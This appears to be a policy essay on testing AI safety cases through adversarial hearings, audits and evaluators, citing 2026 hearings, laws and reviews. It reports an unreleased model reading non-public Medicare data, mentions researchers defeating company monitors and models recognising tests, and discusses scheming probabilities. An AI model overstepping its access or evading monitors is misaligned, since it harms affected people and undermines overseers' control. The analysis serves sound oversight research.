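Clymer and colleagues define a safety case as an argument that the probability of a catastrophe during a set period is below an acceptable limit, for which they give 0.1% as an example. If r is the true probability, the three documents make these claims:

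- Safety case: r is below 0.1%.
- Counter-case: the safety case has not shown that r is below 0.1%.
- Risk case: r is above 0.1%.

A successful counter-case leaves r unknown, which is enough if the developer has to prove that its system is safe. If the developer can proceed unless somebody proves that the system is dangerous, the challenger needs a risk case. A regulator might also want one when nobody can yet write a convincing safety case, because a risk case would describe what could go wrong and how likely that is.

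DeepMind's reviewers wrote counter-cases but said these did not try to show that severe harm would occur. They still had some of the material for a risk case. They followed the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's advice to try to show that a system is unsafe, and they rated how plausible different disasters were. Their ratings were medium to high for a model disabling safeguards, medium for an attack on national infrastructure, and low for help with a biological weapon. They gave no probabilities, so nobody could compare these ratings with a limit such as 0.1%.

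Outsiders would find it hard to estimate the probability of harm, because it depends on who uses the model, what permissions it has and how well the monitors work, and much of that information is inside the company. A challenger can write a good counter-case by finding flaws in a published argument, but would need the company's private information to write a good risk case.

### The Nimrod crash and the dispute over risk cases

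The term "risk case" comes from a British military disaster. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes. In *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, a speech published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, he described how the Ministry of Defence had paid outsiders to prepare the aircraft's safety case in 2004 and 2005. The work produced a large amount of paper, concluded that the aircraft was safe, and missed obvious risks.

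Haddon-Cave called such work "paper safety" and proposed risk cases instead. A safety consultancy's article, Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, lists his six principles for risk cases: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". "Home-grown" seems to respond to the outsourcing of the Nimrod case, and suggests that the organisation responsible for the aircraft would still write the document. Haddon-Cave wanted that organisation to think about danger instead of collecting reassurance, which is a different remedy from having an opponent argue against the safety case.

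Feakins and colleagues claim that the UK Ministry of Defence rejected the idea of risk cases. They add that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them, and that Clymer and colleagues discuss them only briefly. They are concerned partly because the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks, has since cited the recommendation to use risk cases.

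Feakins and colleagues cite two sources for the rejection: a report by the Health Foundation, a British charity, and a paper by the safety researchers Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander. Neither is a decision by the MOD. The official response to Haddon-Cave was more favourable than "rejected" suggests. In a December 2009 statement, he welcomed the defence secretary's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations and counted "a new approach to Safety Cases" among the reforms the ministry would carry out (Haddon-Cave 2009, *Nimrod Review*). At least one acceptance was qualified. The MAA External Audit Panel, which later checked progress on the reforms, recorded that the minister agreed "in principle" to a new regulator for military aviation, with an adjustment. The regulator opened in April 2010.

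The ministry seems to have kept the name "safety case". Undated MOD guidance describes the safety case as a structured written record of safety decisions. Feakins and colleagues also cite evidence from 2014, five years after Haddon-Cave's report, that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case drawn in a standard type of diagram. So risk cases did not replace safety cases in British defence. This is consistent with the minister having rejected the proposal, but it does not establish that the proposal was one of the four he refused, or why he refused it if it was.

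Even a well-documented refusal would be weak evidence against the proposal for AI. The MOD would have been deciding whether to replace one document by the responsible organisation with another by the same organisation. Clymer and colleagues want decision-makers to read two documents with opposite conclusions, which the Nimrod dispute doesn't test. Feakins and colleagues have a stronger objection in the lack of detail. A regulator using risk cases would have to decide who writes them, what evidence the writers can see, and how strong a risk case must be to stop a release.

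## Hearings, audits and resident evaluators in 2026

In October 2026, legislators in New York and Sydney questioned AI companies in public on consecutive days. That spring, lawyers in a California court had cross-examined an AI safety expert. Each of these proceedings had some features of an adversarial hearing, though none was intended to test a safety case.

| | New York City Council, 5 October | Australian Parliament, 6 October | *Musk v. OpenAI*, April and May |
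|---|---|---|---|
| Could witnesses stay away? | SpaceX did, despite a subpoena | OpenAI's chief executive did, and sent a colleague | The court could compel them |
| Did they swear an oath? | Yes | Not reported | Yes |
| Who asked the questions? | Council members | MPs and senators | Each side's lawyers |
| Who received company documents? | There was no opposing party to receive them | There was no opposing party to receive them | Both sides, and the court |
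| Who paid for the challenge? | The city | The Australian public | Musk's side |
| What could follow? | City laws | National laws or investigations | A binding judgment |

### A breach that Australia might not have found

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and read non-public data. OpenAI discovered this in August while checking its training records after the attack on Hugging Face. It told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach, by emailing a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI said the model had not reached any personal health records.

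OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI after the prime minister had announced the breach and OpenAI had apologised for it. In response to the committee's questions, Kwon explained the delay by saying OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first. Asked why nobody had contacted a minister, he said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

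Kwon also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The government was therefore relying on the company to report itself. The government was already considering a law that would make such reports mandatory, and Kwon said OpenAI would welcome one.

Other answers were harder to assess. Kwon said OpenAI had substantially increased the share of its computing power used to improve alignment, to a "low double-digit percentage". An opposing expert would have asked what counted as alignment work and what the share had been before. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the committee that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches in Australia. That is reassuring only if the review would have found one. OpenAI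 had taken at least six weeks to notice its own breach, so the committee had good reason to ask in detail how Anthropic searched.

The committee's choice of witness was also limited, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear. The Straits Times regretted the lost publicity, but the employees who decided to wait might have been better able than either man to explain what happened. In October a government task force was investigating the breaches, and the government was considering whether OpenAI had broken Australian law.

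### Asking for a number in New York

The New York City Council had more trouble getting companies to attend. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to appear after the council's speaker, Julie Menin, warned that she could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company, was subpoenaed but replied by letter that it wanted to work with the city and would not attend. CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reports that the city was taking legal action, so how quickly the subpoena takes effect depends on the court.

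The companies that came testified to the council under oath, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Jacob Coxon, Alex Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo, former researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, took part in the same hearing as well-informed critics. But they could not question the companies.

Menin asked each company to put a number on the risk of the worst catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development, said that she did not know the number and that it didn't matter whether it was 1%, 10% or 20%, since none of these was acceptable. She said the important thing was not to train a model without an "extremely strong case" that people could keep it under control. Menin called this "flippant at best" (KSAT, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council as local governments take*, 2026) and concluded that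 no company there could quantify the risk.

Dwyer had a point, because a probability invented on the spot would have given the council very little information. But if 1% is too high, a developer still has to say what probability would be low enough. Layfield had found the same gap at Sizewell, where the board had not fully justified its safety criterion. Without a stated limit, nobody can tell whether a safety case is extremely strong.

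A questioner could also have followed up on Dwyer's answer by asking whether OpenAI had made an extremely strong case for each model it was then training, who outside the company had read those cases, and whether anyone had rejected one. OpenAI had published its proposal for safety cases a week earlier, so a lawyer who had prepared with safety engineers could have asked whether the company already met each requirement in it. The Union of Concerned Scientists had prepared for the cooling hearings in much this way.

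The format also protected the critics. Coxon said it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on its current path. At an adversarial hearing, the companies could have asked him how he had arrived at that probability.

Menin was also less neutral than an inspector. She had asked Coxon to testify, and she was promoting a package of bills to regulate the companies. The council was considering ten bills, including one that would require third-party approval for some AI systems before anyone could use them in the city. Legislators may reasonably use a hearing to build support for a law, but that goal gives them less reason to examine the design of one test in detail. The questioning produced a sworn statement that OpenAI had no figure for the risk, but very little information about any particular model.

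### A safety expert at the wrong trial

*Musk v. OpenAI* had most of what the legislative hearings lacked. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and sued it in 2024, claiming that its leaders had enriched themselves by adding a for-profit company. Both sides could afford good lawyers, who cross-examined the other side's witnesses and put hundreds of pages of private emails, messages and meeting notes into evidence.

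Musk's only expert on AI technology was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, whose rate was $5,000 an hour. AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". At OpenAI's request, she restricted what Russell could say about the most extreme risks. He talked instead about cybersecurity, the difficulty of controlling AI systems, and how a race between companies could push safety aside.

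OpenAI's lawyers then established that Russell was not assessing the company's structure or its specific safety policies, according to Punto Informatico's *L'unico esperto AI di Musk al processo avverte sui pericoli dell'AGI*. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) concluded that his testimony did not answer the main legal question. The judge's restriction was sensible because the jury had to decide what OpenAI had promised, not whether AI might cause human extinction.

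A challenger's expert at a safety hearing would face the same questioning. The developer's lawyer can ask whether the expert has examined this model, its safeguards and its test records. If not, the rest of their evidence is much less persuasive, however well they understand AI in general. The expert therefore needs access to the system, which a fee of $5,000 an hour does not provide.

The trial's clearest evidence about safety came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. In recorded testimony, she said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

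People had argued about Altman's honesty for years, but Murati made her accusation under oath. She was running a rival AI company by then, which gives some reason for caution, although Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* (2026) reports that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023. If she was right, a false statement from one senior person may be enough to get a model past internal review. Outside reviewers who read only the safety case would be unlikely to discover that the statement was false.

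The court never decided whether she was right. On 18 May the jury found, after about 90 minutes, that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). The jury answered only the questions about time limits, and Musk announced that he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*). A court needs to decide only enough to settle the dispute, but the inspector at a public inquiry has to report on the matters the minister asked about, even if one party has a weak legal claim.

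### Scrutiny away from the public

Most of the new checks that governments and companies set up in 2026 are private. None of them lets an opponent question the developer.

| Form of scrutiny | Can the developer refuse it? | Who sees the evidence? | What can follow from a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audit in Illinois | No, from January 2028, if it is large enough | The auditor; the public gets a summary and a redacted report | Fines for breaking the law |
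| Verification in California | Yes | The auditor | No automatic penalty |
| White House accord | Yes | An outside auditor | Nothing that a court can enforce |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes | The evaluators, except for what the company withholds | Publication, within agreed limits |
| European Commission evaluation | No | The Commission and the experts it appoints | Fines, or an order to restrict or withdraw the model |

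In early July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It was the first state law to require AI developers to hire independent auditors every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement applies to frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI With New Safety*, 2026).

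The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. The law firm Akerman, writing before the governor signed the bill, compared it to American securities law, which requires companies to disclose information but doesn't require anyone to judge whether their shares are a good buy. Such an audit would catch a company that promised a test and skipped it, but could easily miss a bad test. If a framework had called for a staff survey like Anthropic's, a compliance auditor could have confirmed that the survey took place without checking whether the answers were meaningful.

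The developer hires the auditor, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. According to a handout by the software supplier Carahsoft, the company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is at most 0.6% of revenue for even the smallest company covered. Bad publicity may worry a developer more than the fine, depending on how much of the report is redacted.

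California made its scheme voluntary. On 9 September 2026 the governor signed SB 813, which gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria and application requirements for auditors that want to become "independent verification organizations". The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the company under assessment pay the auditor at market rates, provided that the fee does not depend on the result. The auditor therefore cannot earn a higher fee by approving a model, but still has an incentive to approve it because the company can hire a different auditor the following year.

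The organisations must report annually on their methods and on changes in their funding, but SB 813 does not require them to publish their findings. Readers could learn that an auditor's method was sound without learning what it found about a particular model.

A second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. An earlier version, summarised in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, prohibited conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure, and let people report misconduct by auditors.

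SB 813 does leave room for an adversarial test, but only after someone has been hurt. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may treat the fact that an audit took place as relevant but not conclusive. The injured person's lawyers could argue that the audit was careless.

The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker than either state's law. KSAT reports that its steps are voluntary and that it largely lets the companies police themselves. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) lists an outside auditor, internal controls and a board committee among its terms, but a company could go back on its promise and ignore its auditor without breaking the law.

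Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators can watch the work as it happens and question the engineer who did it, so they can learn things that would be hard to bring out at a hearing. METR's researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic defeating its monitors, which could not have been done at a hearing. But evaluators depend on the company for access, and METR and Apollo have both worked under limits on what they could learn or repeat. If the company refuses to answer a question, an evaluator can report the refusal or leave, but cannot compel an answer.

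The European Commission has more formal power. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by alerting the Commission to a risk. Since 2 August 2026, a company that refuses access or supplies misleading information has risked a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, compared with $3 million in Illinois. The Commission's procedure is inquisitorial, since officials choose the questions and hear the company's reply. It could compel answers that resident evaluators cannot, but it depends on officials knowing what to ask.

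### Why auditors want to work in private

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument for private scrutiny. It calls for independent experts to verify developers' safety claims using unpublished information, including model internals, training processes and interviews with staff. It argues that publication alone is not enough, because many of the important details are legitimately secret and most readers could not interpret them without expert help. Publishing those secret details could help thieves or competitors.

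The paper grades audits by how much they take on trust. There are four AI Assurance Levels:

- AAL-1 is the best of what happens today. The auditor depends heavily on information from the company, and mostly assesses a particular system.
- AAL-2 involves more access to unpublished information and less reliance on the company's word, and looks at risks across the whole company.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 take progressively less for granted. At AAL-4 the auditor could rule out deception by the company on anything that mattered.

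Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies. They say the upper two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The scale would be useful in any safety hearing because people using it must state how they know something. METR, for example, could not verify some of the computing power figures Anthropic gave it. Marking a conclusion "AAL-1" gives readers some warning that the auditor took such figures on trust.

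Each audit would also state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and the conclusions would lapse when those conditions changed. These conditions resemble the scope of a safety case. Automated checks would run continuously between full audits to detect changes, since an AI system can change within days.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough to AI. He proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and a developer that met its certifying body's standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing its models. The bodies would compete on cost, methods and technical standards, and the government would oversee them to prevent them from competing on leniency.

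Ball's incentive is attractive because it gives a company a reason to accept scrutiny before any law requires it. But it replaces some public scrutiny with private scrutiny, because people who lose the right to sue also lose the chance to obtain documents and cross-examine the company's engineers. A certifier's mistake might then go unnoticed for longer, since the people with the strongest reason to look for it could no longer do so in court.

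California considered a similar bargain in the 2025 version of SB 813, which would have given civil immunity for harm from models that a private body had certified (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). The version that became law dropped the immunity, which had been the main reason for a company to volunteer for certification.

### Who checks the auditor

One objection to both proposals is that the public cannot verify how well the checking was done. A short statement that a model passed its audit might read the same whether the auditor spent three months looking for flaws or three days accepting the company's explanations. Over time, a company that can choose its auditor has reason to prefer one who accepts its explanations.

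To reduce this danger, Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial relationships, restrict moves between auditing and industry, and set standard terms so that companies could not shop for a favourable auditor. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects the auditors of American listed companies, with government backing and the power to withdraw accreditation. Such a body could inspect the files and find the three-day audit, but the public would then have to trust that body instead, because the full reports would go to company boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators.

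Some of the paper's co-authors work at METR and Apollo, which already evaluate AI companies and would gain influence from a larger auditing system. This potential gain is a reason to have people other than evaluators help write the evaluation rules. It does not make the co-authors wrong, and according to the paper, not all of them endorse every claim.

METR's published reviews partly answer the complaint about secrecy. METR gave reasons for each objection, so an outsider could see, without reading any secret documents, why Anthropic's staff survey was such weak evidence. If every auditor published its reasoning in that much detail, the public could catch some bad audits, but it still could not tell when an auditor had left a question out.

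An opponent is useful for exactly that, and the argument for confidentiality does not exclude one. Brundage and colleagues show that an expert has to see the secrets, but that expert need not be neutral. A challenger's expert could sign the same restrictive agreement as an auditor. The company would object more strongly, because it has less reason to trust a critic's discretion, but that is an objection to particular people, and vetting them could address it.

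Nobody appears to have published a proposal for an inquiry-style hearing on an AI safety case. The "trial" that Clymer and colleagues suggested consists of reading two documents. Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers in Musk's case that a federal court might one day hold a trial on the safety risks of AI, according to AP's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney in trial over company’s evolution from* (2026). Such a lawsuit would probably begin after an accident, when the developer had already acted on its safety case.

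## Speed, changing models and secrecy

An AI company that had to defend a safety case at a public hearing would probably raise three objections. The first is that newer models would overtake the one in dispute before the inspector reported. The second is that the disputed model would change during the hearing, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. The third is that much of the evidence would be too sensitive to present in public.

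### How long a hearing takes and how long a model leads

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single measure of AI models' ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

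*Sizewell B Inquiry*, the National Archives' catalogue entry for the inquiry's papers, gives the dates of the slowest case. The board applied for consent on 30 January 1981, two years before the hearings opened. The hearings ran for 786 days, or 112 weeks, which is long enough for 16 models in a row to lead the index for seven weeks each.

| Proceeding | Dates | Weeks | Seven-week leads |
|---|---|---|---|
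| Sizewell B, application to consent | 30 January 1981 to March 1987 | 319 | 46 |
| Sizewell B, hearings | 11 January 1983 to 7 March 1985 | 112 | 16 |
| Sizewell B, writing most of the report | 7 March 1985 to 5 December 1986 | 91 | 13 |
| American cooling hearings, opening to final rule | 27 January 1972 to 28 December 1973 | 100 | 14 |
| Aspartame board, hearing to decision | 30 January to 1 October 1980 | 35 | 5 |
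| Outside review of DeepMind's safety case | Three months | 13 | 1.9 |
| METR's review of the automated-research section | 6 March to 8 May 2026 | 9 | 1.3 |
| METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 11 February to 12 March 2026 | 4 | 0.6 |

The last row measures time from the date of the report that METR (2026) reviewed, so METR's work may have taken less than four weeks.

Sizewell is an extreme comparison. Hansard records Peter Walker calling it the longest and most exhaustive planning inquiry in British history. If it had sat five days a week instead of about three, its 340 days of hearings would have taken 68 weeks instead of 112. That is still nearly ten times the lead, and Layfield would still have had to write his report. The aspartame board heard all its evidence in three days but took another eight months to issue a decision. Limiting speeches would therefore save less time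 than a developer might hope, unless the inspector also had to write quickly.

The seven-week figure slightly overstates the problem, because it measures how soon any company overtakes the leader, whereas a hearing would concern one company's model. In Epoch AI's table of release dates, OpenAI's main models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 came out 4 to 14 weeks apart, and Anthropic's from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 came out 6 to 10 weeks apart. The median of these seven gaps is ten weeks.

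METR's nine-week review would have just fit into a gap of that length if it had begun on the day of release. But it began a month after the release of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in the sixth week of the review. In April Anthropic also announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find software vulnerabilities by itself, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). METR's May review did not cover that model.

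In these comparisons, the developer can carry on while the hearing takes place. The Central Electricity Generating Board had to wait, because the law required a minister's consent before it could build. A government could make an AI company wait in the same way. Waiting nine weeks would delay the company by most of a model generation. That is a serious burden, but a government might reasonably impose it for a dangerous model. Waiting four years would end the company's chance of competing. An inquiry as long as Sizewell's would therefore be too slow for a single model, but a hearing of a few weeks could still be practical.

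### If nobody can write a convincing case in time

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that if AI develops quickly, companies will probably not produce a safety case for a hearing to test. He means a demanding kind of case, one showing that a company's AI carries a total risk of perhaps 0.25% or less of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. If AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all mental work arrives within four years of his writing, he thinks the chance that companies will manage to write such a case for it is below 20%.

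Part of his argument is arithmetic about scheming. If all the evidence from testing and research turned out well, which he considers unlikely, he could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance that a model is scheming to about 3%. That is still 12 times the limit. The developer would have to make up the difference by showing that its safeguards would contain a model that was scheming:

- safeguards that cut the risk fourfold would leave 0.75%;
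- safeguards that cut it tenfold would leave 0.3%, still slightly above the limit.

Greenblatt thinks there is about a 40% chance that a company could not achieve a tenfold reduction without becoming hopelessly uncompetitive. The developer would also have to show that the most capable governments could not steal the model, and he doubts that any company could do this within four years.

Earlier AI systems might help by speeding up safety research. On an optimistic assumption, a year of work at three times the normal rate and a year at ten times would produce 11 more years of research than two normal years, though delays might halve that gain. But most of the gain would come from the systems that made the tenfold rate possible, and the developer would first need good evidence that those systems weren't sabotaging the research.

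Greenblatt doesn't expect companies to stop if they can't write a safety case, because the pause might last for years and competitors would overtake them. He thinks a relatively careful company probably shouldn't stop alone, since it could use its own AI to reduce the risks others create. He would rather researchers collect evidence of danger that might persuade people to act.

Greenblatt also complains that writing a safety case encourages researchers to argue for safety instead of looking for evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is really describing paper safety. This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't solve the engineers' lack of time.

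Joshua Clymer, who has worked on safety cases for AI since 2024, is more hopeful. He imagines a chain in which people check one AI system carefully, use it to help develop and check a more capable one, and repeat this until they reach a system far beyond human ability. He thinks this could justify more than 90% confidence that the final system is safe. But a 10% risk is 40 times Greenblatt's limit, and errors accumulate along the chain. If each of ten steps is 99% reliable, the whole chain is only about 90% reliable (0.99^10). The two disagree less than they seem to, because Clymer doesn't expect companies to be able to give high assurance against extinction-level threats for at least five years.

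Buhl and colleagues think companies can already write rudimentary safety cases, although cases for future systems will probably need research breakthroughs. A hearing could examine the simpler cases now. It would also be useful if Greenblatt is right, because an inspector can find that a developer has failed to prove its case. If the inspector could stop the developer, that finding would force the pause Greenblatt doesn't expect companies to choose. If not, it would still provide the kind of public evidence of danger he wants. His argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that developers would pass such a hearing than to doubt that the hearing would be useful.

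### What changes after the developer writes the case

Four parts of an AI system can change after its developer has written a safety case:

- **Weights:** the numbers a model learns in training. Further training changes them, sometimes without changing the model's name.
- **Surrounding software:** the instructions, memory, tools and permissions that the model works with. A model that failed every practice break-in might succeed with a better hacking tool or more time.
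- **Safeguards:** the monitors, filters and people that check what the model does. If the company halves the share of activity it monitors, the risk can rise although the model is the same.
- **Use:** who has access and what they do with it. A model that was safe with twenty researchers may not be safe when the whole company uses it to write security software.

The scope of a safety case, also called its scope of applicability, can allow for changes to the model. Otherwise, every minor update would require a new case. For example, Anthropic claimed that its 2025 pilot report covered future models within a specified scope, according to METR (2025).

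Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" as a safety margin below the level of ability that it considers dangerous. If a model stays below the threshold, DeepMind assumes that the models it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay below the dangerous level. This assumption holds only if models improve between rounds by less than the margin.

Epoch AI's index gives a rough idea of how large the margin has to be. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored 158.6 in April 2026, 37 weeks later. At that rate a developer gains about 4 points in four months, the period that DeepMind's scheming case was supposed to cover. Such a case would need a margin of more than 4 points, plus a large allowance for error, because the index's uncertainty range for GPT-5 alone runs from 147 to 156. A real case would also need to measure the dangerous ability itself, which may improve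 faster than the average.

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower than GPT-5, while GPT-5.2, released four weeks after GPT-5.1, scored about 4 points higher. Opus 4.7 scored less than one point above Opus 4.6. A rule that reopened the safety case for every new version would have wasted time on GPT-5.1, and it would miss changes to tools or monitoring made without a new version number.

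*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that a developer state in advance what observed behaviour would invalidate its case. A fuller list of conditions that should void a case might look like this:

- The model exceeds a stated score on a test, or does so well that the test no longer reveals anything.
- The developer gives it a tool or permission that the case did not consider.
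- Monitoring falls below the stated level, or somebody finds a practical way to defeat it.
- People outside the stated group of users get access.
- Somebody finds a serious error in the evidence, or the model does something that the case called very unlikely.
- The stated period ends.

When a safety case is void, its argument no longer supports its conclusion, but the system is not necessarily dangerous. The developer might restore the case within a day by repeating one test. However, the developer will normally be the first to know that a condition that voids the case has occurred, and it may not notice promptly. OpenAI, for example, was late to discover its Australian breach.

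Nuclear regulators manage change by giving permission in stages, with separate decisions before a company builds a reactor, loads its fuel and makes later modifications that affect safety. An AI developer could likewise return for a short hearing on whatever had changed. Sizewell's design was unfinished too, so it makes more sense to hold hearings on a changing system in stages than to hold none.

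### Questions that one hearing could settle for many models

Some claims in a safety case remain much the same when the developer replaces the model. The American cooling hearings dealt with a comparable claim, since almost every commercial reactor relied on the same kind of calculation. A hearing on AI could examine such claims once and apply the findings to several models.

Whether a test is valid is a good question for a hearing, because experts could argue about it for weeks without delaying a particular release. The narrowness of DeepMind's awareness tests would limit what could be learned from them about any model, and the vague answers on Anthropic's staff survey would be a problem whichever model the survey covered. But a finding that a test is valid may not hold for a more capable model, which could recognise the test and behave differently.

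Findings of weaknesses in monitoring would also last for a while, because a monitor that misses an attack a human expert devised with modest effort is weak whichever model it is watching. Evidence that a monitor works is less certain to last. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning may work well until the developer builds a model that can plan without writing anything down.

A company's processes probably change most slowly. Relevant questions include who can veto a release, whether staff can object without losing their jobs, and how the company checks that it tested the version it is about to deploy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* has already assessed companies as well as individual models, as they were between 16 February and 16 March 2026.

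Even company-level assessments can soon seem out of date. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events only up to 15 July, a delay that Mowshowitz said would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. A general hearing would therefore need a scope and an expiry date for its findings, as a safety case does.

Another danger of general hearings is that a general finding can exclude a good objection to a particular system. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally doesn't let challengers dispute its rules in a hearing on one reactor, although they can ask for an exception in special circumstances. This restriction stops challengers from repeating the same argument at every site. Exceptions would have to be easier to get for AI, because a finding about last year's models is weaker evidence about this year's models than a finding about one pipe is about another pipe of the same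 design. The government would also have to decide whether companies could release models during the general hearing, as the Atomic Energy Commission let reactors go ahead in 1972.

### Four kinds of secret

Secrecy can protect the public, but it can also keep bad arguments from being challenged. Kay, in *Meeting of closed minds*, blames the failures of Britain's nuclear programme on the arrogance and secretiveness of people who thought that only they were competent to judge it. A hearing would need ways to keep real secrets without letting developers avoid outside scrutiny.

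Courts and inquiries have four main ways to protect sensitive evidence. They can hold a closed session, which excludes the public and sometimes the opposing party. They can issue a protective order, which lets named people read documents but forbids them to share the contents or use the documents outside the proceedings. They can appoint a security-cleared advocate to act for a party who isn't allowed to see the evidence. Or they can publish a summary that leaves out the sensitive details.

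| Material | Closed session | Protective order | Cleared advocate | Published summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial secrets, such as a model's architecture | For some questions to witnesses | Usually enough | Unnecessary | Possible, with more detail later |
| Security details, such as how to fool a monitor | Necessary | Enough for minor weaknesses | Useful for serious ones | Can state how serious the weakness is |
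| Dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon | Necessary | Too weak by itself | Necessary, with a cleared scientist | Can give results without methods |
| Personal data, such as users' conversations | Rarely necessary | Useful for original records | Unnecessary | Easy once names are removed |

Commercial secrets are the easiest of these to manage in an adversarial hearing, because courts regularly protect them in disputes between companies. A protective order can bar an expert from working for a competitor for a year or two. Since companies replace their models so quickly, many of these secrets should soon lose value, and the inspector could then publish more of the evidence.

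Security details are harder to handle because publishing them could help both human attackers and AI models. If a transcript explained how a researcher had deceived a company's monitors, developers might later include it in training data, and a model could learn the method. The public can still learn a good deal without the method. For example, METR's published account of its attack on Anthropic's monitors described how little effort the attack had taken.

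A leak of dangerous knowledge could do harm for decades, and punishing the person responsible would not undo it. But an inspector rarely needs to see the dangerous instructions. The parties are more likely to argue about whether the test resembled the real task, how much the model helped and what a beginner could have achieved without it. A cleared biologist could read the full test and answer those questions without revealing much.

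A summary can mislead readers, as Anthropic's miscounted survey answer shows, so someone on the opposing side should read the original and approve the summary. The DeepMind reviewers also wanted developers to disclose when they were withholding evidence, explain the evidence's role in the argument, and show it to trusted outsiders where possible.

### What happens when one side can't see the evidence

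Britain has used security-cleared advocates since the late 1990s, when Parliament first provided for them in immigration cases that involved national security. In *Al Rawi v Security Service* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not allow secret evidence in ordinary civil claims without Parliament's authority. Parliament gave them that authority in the Justice and Security Act 2013.

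In this closed material procedure, the government shows its secret evidence to the judge and to a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who represents the excluded party's interests. The advocate can question the government's witnesses in the closed session and argue that the government should disclose more. The advocate can talk freely to the excluded party before seeing the secret evidence, but afterwards needs the court's permission to discuss the case with that party, and the government can object.

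To see why this is unfair, suppose there is secret evidence that a man met a terrorist in Leeds on 3 March. The special advocate can ask whether the source is reliable, but can't ask the man where he was that day. If he was in hospital, nobody in the closed session would know.

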